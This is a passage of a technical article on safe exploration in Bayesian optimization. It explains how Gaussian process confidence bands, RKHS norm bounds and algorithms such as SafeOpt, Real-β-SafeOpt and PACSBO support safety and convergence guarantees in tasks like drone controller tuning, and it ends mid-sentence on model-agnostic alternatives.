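# Safe exploration without Gaussian processes: which other models can carry safety and convergence guarantees

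## What does safe exploration promise, and what does a Gaussian process do for it?

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error without crossing a safety limit that the learner must locate along the way. The subject lies between machine learning and control engineering, and its applications range from robot tuning to medical stimulation. The best-known algorithms with mathematical proofs of safety model the unknown limit with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that, once updated with measurements, gives a prediction and an uncertainty at each point. Many other models can predict an unknown function, but whether they can support the same proofs depends on what exactly the GP contributes.

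A drone's flight controller has a few adjustable gains. An engineer wants the gains that keep the drone closest to its planned path, but can only learn how a setting performs by flying it. Some settings make the drone overshoot and hit something. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a real quadrotor under safety constraints. They suggest measuring collision risk by the smallest distance to the obstacle over the whole flight. They explain that this measure has to be separate from performance because high gains can give a low average tracking error and still make the drone overshoot.

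### The problem and its two promises

The learner chooses settings, called inputs, from a set $D$. The reward function $f$ measures performance and the constraint function $g$ measures safety. Both are defined on $D$, and both are unknown. An input $x$ is safe when $g(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is a threshold that the engineer fixes in advance, such as half a metre of clearance. In round $t$ the learner chooses an input $x_t$ and receives noisy measurements of $f(x_t)$ and $g(x_t)$. Proofs usually assume that the noise averages to zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a stated scale $R$. Zero-mean noise that always stays between $-R$ and $R$ satisfies this assumption.

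The learner also starts with a safe seed $S_0$, a non-empty set of inputs known to be safe. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's experience often supplies one, typically a setting that performs poorly. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, explain why the learner needs both a seed and an assumption about the regularity of $g$. Without a seed, the first trial may fail. If $g$ can jump arbitrarily between neighbouring inputs, measurements at safe inputs carry no information about untried ones.

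Safety constraints are stricter than the usual constraints in optimization. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes feasibility constraints, which can be violated without serious consequences, from safety constraints, whose violation breaks the equipment or kills someone. Some of the work it surveys allows a small number of failures, but the proofs discussed here allow none.

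A safe exploration algorithm must guarantee both safety and convergence. Safety means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial satisfies $g(x_t) \ge h$, where $\delta$ is a failure probability chosen by the user. Convergence means that, after enough rounds, the algorithm names an input whose reward is close to the best obtainable. Neither guarantee implies the other. A learner that repeats the seed setting forever is safe but learns nothing about the rest of $D$. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the input with the highest plausible reward, provably achieves good long-run reward but has no protection against unsafe trials.

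"The best obtainable" needs a definition, because a safe learner cannot hope for the best input in all of $D$. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gave the one that most later work has adapted. Suppose the learner can measure $g$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ at any input that it already knows to be safe, and suppose $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (such an $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g$). Then a safe input $x'$ certifies every $x$ with

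$$g(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. The new inputs certify further ones, and so on until the set stops growing. Call the final set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. No learner with this knowledge could ever certify more, and so the target is $f^*_\varepsilon$, the best reward inside it. A superb setting on the far side of a stretch of dangerous ones does not count, since no sequence of safe trials could show that it is safe.

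### One band for every round and every input

To try something new, the learner needs a lower limit on $g$ at a point where it has no measurement. It computes two curves from the data, a lower limit $\ell_t$ and an upper limit $u_t$, and the safety proof rests on their forming a valid confidence band:

$$\Pr\big(\ell_t(x) \le g(x) \le u_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in D \text{ and all } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

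Both occurrences of "for all" are inside the probability, which is much more demanding than requiring each trial to be safe with high probability on its own. If each trial were safe with probability 95%, independently of the rest, a run of 100 trials would stay safe throughout with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. To keep 95% for the whole run, the engineer could allow each trial a failure probability of $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. The sum of these probabilities bounds the total risk even if the trials are dependent, as they are in practice because each choice depends on earlier measurements. If the run has no fixed end, the allowed failure probabilities must shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay below $\delta$.

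The band must hold at every input for a different reason. The learner uses the band to choose inputs, and those with a high lower limit are disproportionately likely to be ones where noise has pushed the limit too high. The error rate at the chosen inputs can therefore exceed the error rate at an input fixed before seeing the data. A band that covers all inputs simultaneously avoids this problem, whatever rule the learner uses to choose.

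### What Gaussian process regression computes

A Gaussian process produces such a band in closed form. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that states how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-s^2/2\rho^2)$, where $s$ is the distance between the inputs and the length scale $\rho$ sets how far the influence of a measurement reaches. Before any data, the model assigns each value $g(x)$ a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $k(x,x)$. After measurements $y_1,\dots,y_t$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$ the distribution is still normal, with mean and variance

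$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each measured input, and $\lambda$ is the model's noise variance. The posterior mean $\mu_t$ is the prediction, and the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t$ is its uncertainty.

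Suppose there is a single measurement, with value 1, and $\lambda = 0.01$. At a tenth of a length scale from the measured input, the prediction is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14. At one length scale, it is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At three length scales, the prediction is back almost to zero and the standard deviation to 1, as if there were no data. The formula for $\sigma_t$ depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the measured values $y$. So if the real $g$ varies faster than the kernel assumes, the computed uncertainty does not widen in response, which is one reason the guarantees can fail in practice.

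So something has to tie the true function to the kernel, and in most of the proofs it is the RKHS norm. Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps $k(x_j,\cdot)$ and their limits. The norm $\|g\|_k$ measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that changes by one unit over one length scale must have a norm of at least 1.1. To make the same change over a tenth of a length scale it needs a norm of at least 10. These figures come from a general inequality,

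$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le \|g\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')},$$

which Turchetta and colleagues read as a Lipschitz condition in a distance that the kernel itself defines. For the squared exponential kernel the square root is never more than $s/\rho$, so a function with norm at most $B$ has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most $B/\rho$. The implication does not run backwards: a function can satisfy a Lipschitz bound and still have a huge or infinite norm. Bounding the norm is the stronger assumption of the two.

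### SafeOpt, round by round

Sui and colleagues built their algorithm, SafeOpt, from these parts. They used a single function as both reward and constraint. This suits the therapy they had in mind, electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where every stimulus should produce at least a minimum response. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to constraints separate from the reward. A round of the extended version with one constraint goes as follows.

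The algorithm first computes the band $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t \sigma_{t-1}(x)$ for $f$ and for $g$, which is valid only if the multiplier $\beta_t$ is large enough. It then intersects each band with those from all earlier rounds, so lower limits can only rise and a certified input stays certified. At the seed, the lower limit for $g$ starts at $h$.

An input $x'$ belongs to the certified safe set $S_t$ if some input $x$ from the previous set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. For example, if the lower limit on the drone's clearance at the current gain is 0.8 m, the threshold is 0.5 m, and clearance changes by at most 2 m per unit of gain, then every gain within 0.15 units of the current one is certified. If the band is valid, every certified input is safe because $g(x') \ge g(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$.

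The algorithm considers two kinds of input in $S_t$ worth testing, expanders and maximizers. An expander is an input that might enlarge $S_t$. If the upper limit at the same gain is 1.1 m, a favorable measurement could certify gains up to 0.3 units away, and the gain is an expander if any of those are not yet in $S_t$. A maximizer is an input that might still be the best, because its upper limit on the reward is at least as high as the highest lower limit on the reward in $S_t$. The algorithm tests the expander or maximizer with the widest band, records the measurements and starts again. At any time it recommends the certified input with the highest lower limit on the reward.

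For the original algorithm Sui and colleagues proved both promises in one theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and from round $t^*$ onwards the recommendation is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*_\varepsilon$, where $t^*$ is the first round with

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ depends only on the noise level of the model, $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of inputs reachable with perfect measurements, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about the function. The argument proceeds in stages. While the safe set stays the same, repeated trials shrink the widest band. Once every expander's band is narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next measurement enlarges the set or the set already contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The set is finite, so the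 stages must end. Safety requires only a valid band and the Lipschitz constant, while convergence also requires the band to shrink at a known rate.

An experiment in the same paper shows the difference between the two promises. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different seeds, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that picks the certified input with the highest upper limit on the reward. Both almost never sampled below the threshold. The simpler rule sometimes stalled at a local optimum because it did not test the low-reward inputs at the edge of the safe set that would have allowed the set to expand. SafeOpt does test them, but Turchetta and colleagues objected that it explores the entire boundary, including parts that have no bearing on the optimum. They proposed a scheme that checks the safety of an input only when an optimizer selects it.

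The recipe's weakness is its dependence on $L$. If $L$ is too small, the certificate is false; if it is too large, the safe set barely grows. *Transductive Active Learning: Theory and Applications* (2024) describes $L$ as an extra safety-critical setting that users typically do not know, and adds that the worst-case value implied by the kernel is usually so large that expansion stops. Sui and colleagues had already noted that in practice one can leave $L$ out and certify an input when its own lower limit clears the threshold, $\ell_t(x) \ge h$, and later versions did so. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) redefined the expanders to match. It counts $x$ as an expander if refitting the Gaussian process, as though a trial at $x$ had returned its upper limit, would bring a new input above the threshold. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian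 Processes* (2018) recommends the same modification where a good estimate of $L$ is hard to get. Without $L$, safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process's band.

### Two readings of the guarantee

Everything now depends on the multiplier $\beta_t$, and there are two ways to justify it. They differ in what they take to be random.

In the Bayesian reading the prior is literally true: a random draw from the Gaussian process produced $g$, and the noise is normal. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, work in this setting and certify inputs by $\ell_t(x) \ge h$ with no Lipschitz constant. Their multiplier, which goes back to the original analysis of GP-UCB, is

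$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\!\big(2|D|\,t^2\pi^2/6\delta\big)}.$$

This formula splits the risk much as the 100-trial example did. The factor 2 covers the two functions, $|D|$ covers the inputs, and $\pi^2t^2/6$ makes each round's share of the risk small enough that the shares add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds. With 2,500 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier in round 100 is about 6.5. The formula doesn't use a norm bound. But the 95% is an average over all the functions that the prior might have produced, so it isn't a guarantee for the particular $g$ of the engineer's drone.

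The frequentist reading takes $g$ as fixed and leaves only the noise random. It assumes that $g$ lies in the RKHS of the kernel with norm at most a known number $B$. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $x$ and all $t \ge 1$ at once,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(x) - g(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad \beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

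The two terms of $\beta_t$ account for two sources of error. The first is smoothing, which would make the posterior mean differ from $g$ by at most $B\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ at $x$ even if the data were noiseless. The second is noise. In the second term, $R$ is the sub-Gaussian scale of the noise, $\delta$ is the failure probability for the entire run, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the maximum information gain, the largest mutual information that any $t-1$ noisy measurements could have with the function values under the model. The information gain replaces the number of inputs in the Bayesian formula, so $D$ may be infinite. It stays small for smooth kernels, growing no faster than $(\ln t)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions. For the Matérn kernels, which admit rougher functions, Chowdhury and Gopalan use a bound that is a power of $t$ times a logarithm.

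The multiplier can depend more on the norm bound $B$ than on the confidence level. With $B = 2$, $R = 1$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 6.2. Tightening $\delta$ to 0.001 raises it only to 7.1, whereas doubling $B$ raises it to about 8.2. Yet $B$ is the one number in the formula that the engineer has no obvious way to find out. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) identifies it as a main obstacle to safety in practice.

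The formula also gives a much narrower band than the earlier frequentist one used in SafeOpt's own theorem, whose squared multiplier is $2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$. With the same values, noise between $-1$ and $1$, and $t = 100$, that older multiplier is about 810. If the engineer measures a single input $n$ times and the model uses $\lambda = 1$, the standard deviation there is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. With the multipliers held fixed, estimating $g$ to within one unit takes 38 flights with the newer band and more than 650,000 with the older one. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) narrows the limits further by solving a small convex optimization problem at each input.

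Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist assumption implies the other. For a kernel with an infinite-dimensional function space, such as the squared exponential, a random draw from the Gaussian process on a continuous domain has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one. Such a draw satisfies the Bayesian assumption but violates the frequentist one, which requires a finite norm.

In the frequentist reading, nobody has to believe the prior. Chowdhury and Gopalan call it "only an aid to algorithm design", and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could pick the function, provided its norm stays under the bound. The posterior mean solves an ordinary fitting problem. It is the function that minimizes the squared errors plus $\lambda$ times its squared RKHS norm. One can also compute $\sigma_t$ without using a probability distribution over functions.

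"Safe exploration without a Gaussian process prior" can therefore mean giving up the prior but keeping the kernel, as the 2017 theorem already does. It can also mean replacing the kernel with another source of prior, such as a probability distribution on the weights of a neural network, or giving up both and relying on something like a Lipschitz bound alone. Linear models are a borderline case. With the kernel $k(x,x') = x^\top x'$, the RKHS contains exactly the linear functions, the norm bound becomes a bound on the length of the weight vector, and $\gamma_t$ grows only as $d \ln t$, so one can describe the same learner as a Gaussian process or as least squares.

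## How reliable are the Gaussian process guarantees in practice?

The safety proof for SafeOpt covers a confidence band with a particular multiplier $\beta_t$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every earlier implementation they knew of replaced this multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant. The 2015 quadrotor experiments used 2, and later robotics papers used 3 or 4. These programs choose inputs as SafeOpt does, but the theorem no longer applies to them. The issue is still current because Gaussian processes are a common way to model an unknown safety constraint, according to Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

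A multiplier of 2 is presumably popular because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. That percentage applies to a single input fixed before the data arrive, and neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist reading of the guarantee justifies using 2 for a whole run. The multiplier in round 100 of the Bayesian example with 2,500 inputs was about 6.5. In the frequentist reading, the multiplier depends on the norm bound $B$.

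In the frequentist formula, with noise scale $R = 0.1$, information gain $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the noise term is $0.1\sqrt{2(10 + 1 + \ln 20)} \approx 0.53$, so $\beta$ is about 1.5 if $B = 1$ and about 10.5 if $B = 10$. Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 0.8 m at some gain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the threshold is 0.5 m. The lower limit is 0.65 m if $B = 1$, so the drone may fly, but it falls to $-0.25$ m if $B = 10$, and the drone must not fly. The constant $\beta = 2$ is large enough here only if the norm of the true function is below about 1.5.

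### Testing the constant and the wrong bound

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band on its own. They generated 100 random functions from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random inputs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average (about 4,450). So $\beta = 2$ must have worked almost always for some functions and almost never for others, and an engineer wouldn't know which kind they had.

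A band can miss the function somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, because the learner may never go there. So they also ran SafeOpt itself, for 20 rounds at a time and 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made part of the domain unsafe, and supplied a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant. One version used $\beta = 2$. The others used a multiplier that the theory supports:

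$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K_t/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The determinant depends on the inputs that the learner has tried. It replaces the maximum information gain, which is often hard to compute. Fiedler and colleagues use the name Real-β-SafeOpt for SafeOpt with this multiplier. They do not claim that the mathematics is new, since the bound follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis, but they knew of no earlier implementation.

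The table gives the results from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, with $\delta = 0.01$ in the Real-β-SafeOpt rows. The last column is scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's true maximum is 100%.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
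| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the correct norm, a million runs produced no unsafe trial. With $B = 2.5$, the failure rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times the 1% that $\delta$ allows. The average in the table, 0.859%, is below that limit, but the frequentist guarantee is supposed to hold for every function separately.

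Safety also limited exploration. Even with the exact norm, the algorithm could not begin exploring in three runs out of ten, and doubling the bound raised that to two out of three. This gives engineers a strong incentive to use a constant, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that constants have worked on real robots. But tuning the constant by lowering it until the drone explores and raising it after a crash requires the crashes that safe exploration is meant to prevent.

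### Why neither engineering knowledge nor data supplies the norm bound

The experiment with $B = 10$ used information that no engineer has. In a short version of the paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues write that there is at present no way to derive a reliable bound on the norm from the usual engineering knowledge. The longer paper goes through the known formulas for the norm and finds that they help intuition without yielding a number. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, one of these formulas is

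$$\|g\|_k^2 \;\propto\; \int |\hat g(\omega)|^2\, e^{\rho^2\omega^2/2}\, d\omega,$$

where $\hat g(\omega)$ is the strength of the component of $g$ that oscillates at frequency $\omega$. The weight grows extremely fast with frequency. Take a slowly varying curve and add a ripple over the same long stretch, with a period of one length scale and one ten-thousandth of the amplitude. The formula weights the ripple about 370 million times as heavily as the slow part, so the ripple contributes nearly four times as much to the squared norm. If the clearance varies by a metre, this ripple is a tenth of a millimetre high. No flight test would detect it, and it has no bearing on safety.

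Other hidden details can make the norm arbitrarily large. Suppose the drone has flown at $t$ different gains, and let $z$ be an untried gain between two of them. For the squared exponential kernel, the RKHS contains a function $v$ that equals zero at every tried gain, $-1$ at $z$, and zero again at a distance $s$ from $z$. By the inequality in the previous section, the norm of $v$ is at least $\rho/s$, which is 100 if $s$ is a hundredth of a length scale and 1,000 if it is a thousandth. The functions $g$ and $g + v$ produce the same measurements at the tried gains, but the norm of $g + v$ is at least $\rho/s - \|g\|_k$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. If $g(z)$ is 0.8 m, then $z$ is safe under $g$ but causes a collision under $g + v$.

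Noise-free measurements give a lower bound on the true function's norm, because the smallest-norm function that passes through them all cannot have a larger norm than the true function, which also passes through them. Safety needs an upper bound, and any method that estimates one from data must assume something that rules out dips the measurements missed. Fiedler and colleagues avoid this problem with LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends on limits on the function's slope and the noise instead of on the norm.

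### Estimating the norm from simulated functions

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the norm and try to estimate it. They train a small neural network on artificial functions of known norm. The network computes an initial estimate of $B$ from the norm of the posterior mean, which tends to approach the true norm from below, and a measure of how densely the learner has sampled.

The algorithm then checks the guess against simulated functions. It generates $q$ random functions of the form $\rho_j = \sum_s \alpha_s k(x_s,\cdot)$, each with $\hat N$ terms. The measurements fix some of the coefficients, so that every function fits the data up to noise. The algorithm draws the remaining coefficients at random from $[-\bar\alpha, \bar\alpha]$. It accepts the guess if

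$$B \;\ge\; \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q \|\rho_j\|_k + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest norms that the simulation can produce. If the guess fails, the algorithm simulates more functions, up to a maximum number, and then multiplies the guess by a safety factor.

Instead of requiring a known bound, the method assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the simulated functions. Under this assumption, $B$ is at least the true norm with probability $1-\delta$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expectation. In an example with a true norm of 1 and 5,000 simulated functions, the smallest acceptable $B$ was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

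The assumption is hardly easier to check than a bound on the norm, because it compares the unknown norm with a number that the user's settings largely determine. For a kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$, the average squared norm of such a random function, before fitting it to data, is $\hat N\bar\alpha^2/3$. With Tokmak and colleagues' usual settings, $\hat N = 100$ and $\bar\alpha = 1$, a typical norm is about 5.8. The user chooses $\bar\alpha$ instead of $B$, and they concede that the assumption can fail when $\bar\alpha$ is too small and the true norm is large. An engineer can at least plot the simulated functions and judge whether the real one could be rougher, but a plot would not reveal a narrow dip in the real function.

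One experiment by Tokmak and colleagues shows that the theorem may contribute little. The true norm was 2, and they deliberately gave both algorithms overoptimistic settings, $B = 0.4$ for SafeOpt and $\bar\alpha = 0.04$ for PACSBO. SafeOpt made unsafe trials and PACSBO did not. But with that $\bar\alpha$, a typical simulated norm is only 0.23 before fitting, so almost any guess would pass the check. The neural network, which has no guarantee, protected the learner. PACSBO also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, without a failure in 15 samples. The theorem concerns the norm estimate for one given data set, and they left the proof of safety for a whole run to future work.

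The next paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), gives that proof. It again simulates functions that fit the data, but it sorts them by norm and sets $B$ near the top of the list. With the paper's settings of 1,000 functions, a failure probability $\gamma = 0.1$ for the norm estimate (unrelated to the information gain $\gamma_t$) and a confidence level of $1-\kappa = 0.99$, the rule discards nearly 80 of the largest norms and takes the next one. A neural network can raise this value but not lower it, so the guarantee does not depend on the network. The algorithm also uses $B$ in place of the Lipschitz constant, measuring distance with the kernel. A value that is too low therefore makes both the band and the step from one input to its neighbours unreliable.

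The new assumption is that, given the data, the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The theorem then guarantees, with confidence $1-\kappa$, that all trials are safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. In the experiments $\delta$ was 0.01, and the guaranteed probability of a run without failures was only 89.1%. Convergence to the best reachable input remains unproved.

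In a test on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, where the theorem would allow about 20 failures. But the simulated functions had 500 terms with $\bar\alpha = 1$, which gives a typical norm of about 12.9 before fitting, larger than that of any test function. The test therefore gives little evidence about functions rougher than the simulated ones. The comparisons with SafeOpt are more informative about what happens when the norm bound $B$ is guessed. On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt with $B = 25$ did not find the optimum in the available rounds, and with $B = 1$ it made unsafe trials. The new method found the optimum safely. It also improved controllers in six simulated environments with up to eight adjustable parameters and tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations, without a violation in either case.

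Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it, and that generating the simulated functions amounts to imposing a prior. They describe their setting as essentially Bayesian. Their method therefore replaces a norm bound that nobody can supply with a distribution, which nobody can verify either. This may still be an improvement for an engineer, because the estimate responds to data, but it does not restore the frequentist guarantee for an arbitrary function with a bounded norm.

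Both methods also estimate norms on small regions around the measurements. A function's norm on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole, so local estimates allow narrower bands. Estimating locally makes sense because the function is often roughest in the unsafe part of the domain. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by $a$ at each step. With $a = 0.9999$ the distance slowly shrinks, and with $a = 1.0001$ it grows without limit. Data from the stable side alone give little evidence of how abruptly the function changes at the edge.

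### Noise, kernel settings and related tasks

Besides the norm bound, the formula requires the noise scale $R$. Some noise, such as that of certain radar sensors, has such heavy tails that no finite $R$ is correct. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces $R$ with the assumption that one can sample from the noise distribution, but still assumes that the norm is known. In each round the algorithm draws a batch of simulated noise values and takes the largest magnitude as a limit $\bar\epsilon_t$. For one function, with the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws in round 1 and 158 in round 100. The multiplier becomes the norm plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2}$.

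The noise assumption is easier to check than anything about the norm. An engineer can repeat a flight at a safe setting and record the scatter, although noise that changes with the input may be different at untried settings. The theorem guarantees safety and near-optimality with probability $1-\nu$ and confidence $1-\kappa$, and the experiments used $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$. However, the confidence statement behind the safety proof places "for all rounds" outside the 90% probability, so the 90% applies to each round separately, which is much weaker than a 90% probability for the whole run. The convergence guarantee requires $t$ to grow faster than $\beta_t^2$ times the information gain. Unless the noise dies out, the formula makes $\beta_t^2$ grow at least in proportion to $t$, so this condition may never hold. Tokmak and colleagues say they have no general proof of finite-time convergence.

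In their simulations, the new method performed about as well as the standard one under uniform noise. Under heavy-tailed noise that depended on the input, the standard method made unsafe trials and the new one did not. However, this was to be expected, because they ran the standard method with $R = 10^{-5}$ while the noise scale rose to 0.2 across the domain. A simulated robot arm completed 200 rounds of tuning without a violation. For ordinary Gaussian noise, *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) also provides a more specialized error bound.

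The kernel has its own settings (hyperparameters), and the length scale is usually the most important. Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt on functions from a Matérn kernel. When they made the length scale four times too long but used the norm that was correct for the original kernel, 12.57% of all runs had safety violations. (The paper reports violations in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. That rate is lower than the average, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.) A length scale five times too short made exploration worse. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions, with the right length scale, made almost no difference to performance. But with the squared exponential kernel, a wrong length scale can put the true function outside the RKHS, and then no finite $B$ is correct.

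Ordinary Bayesian optimization re-estimates these settings as data arrive. In safe exploration, the data come only from the certified set, so the estimates may be too smooth if the function varies more sharply at the boundary. Tokmak and colleagues point to a 2019 method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause that gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound until the function space is rich enough to contain the true function. The method has no safety guarantee and no limit on how many rounds this will take. Trials run before then can break the drone, whereas in ordinary optimization they would only be wasted.

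The prior can also be learned from earlier tasks. Because a suitable model is hard to design by hand, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Meta-learning means training on a collection of related tasks to do better on a new one. For a manufacturer that has already tuned many similar drones, the assumption that the next one resembles them is easier to assess than a norm bound, because the manufacturer can compare the drones' designs and flight records.

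Resemblance to earlier drones alone gives only modest confidence in a bound on the new drone's norm, though. If the new drone and $n$ earlier ones are random members of the same family, the chance that its norm exceeds all of theirs is at most $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires 99 earlier drones. The manufacturer would also have to know those 99 norms, but measurements give only lower bounds on them.

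### The cost of computation

Even when every assumption holds, SafeOpt has to compute the band and search for expanders over a finite list of inputs, usually a grid. With 100 values per gain, the grid has a million points for three gains and a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical beyond about three dimensions. The grid comes from SafeOpt's search rule, so replacing the Gaussian process would not remove it. The small regions in the 2025 paper help because the algorithm can grid each one separately.

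The computation required by the Gaussian process itself grows with the number of measurements. The formulas for $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ involve the inverse of a $t \times t$ matrix. The standard method factorizes this matrix in about $t^3/3$ arithmetic operations, which also yields the determinant for $\beta_t$ with almost no extra work. Ten times as many measurements therefore take a thousand times as much work. For 20 flights, the factorization takes fewer than 3,000 operations. For 10,000 measurements, it takes more than 300 billion, and the matrix takes up 800 megabytes; for 100,000, the matrix takes up 80 gigabytes. A program can update the factorization after each measurement instead of starting again, but each update takes on the order of $t^2$ operations, so the total over a whole run is still cubic.

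Controller tuning rarely produces that many data points, because each measurement is a physical experiment, but a robot that records data many times a second can produce them within minutes. Approximations that summarize the data with fewer points need much less computation. However, the theorems about $\beta_t$ apply to the exact posterior mean and standard deviation, so a guarantee for an approximation must also account for the approximation error.

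## What must any replacement model supply?

SafeOpt's safety proof needs a valid confidence band, but the band doesn't have to come from a Gaussian process. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove safety without assuming a particular model. Their only assumption about the constraint function $g$ is that it belongs to a known set of functions $\mathcal F$, the function class. This assumption is called realizability. The class could consist of all linear functions with bounded weights, all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, or two candidate curves.

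In each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses an action, meaning an input. It then sees a loss between 0 and 1 for every action, but a noisy measurement of $g$ only at the action it chose. The losses and the context may change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner sees the context, such as the wind speed, before it chooses. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action that is safe in every round. Convergence here means that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

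### Certified actions and possible actions

Without contexts, the algorithm works as follows. Before the first round, the learner discards every function in $\mathcal F$ that makes some action in the safe seed unsafe. Call the remaining class $\mathcal F_0$. A forecasting method then predicts the value of $g$ at each action the learner takes. Any method will do if its forecasts $\hat z_t$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

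$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat z_t - g(x_t)\big)^2 \le Q_T$$

for a known number $Q_T$. Such methods exist for many classes. For a finite class, $Q_T$ can be of order $\ln|\mathcal F|$, and for linear functions of $d$ variables it can be of order $d\ln T$. The measurements need not even be numerical. If the learner receives only a yes or no whose probability depends on $g(x_t)$ in a known way, logistic regression can supply the forecasts.

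In round $t$ the learner keeps the functions that stay close to the forecasts so far:

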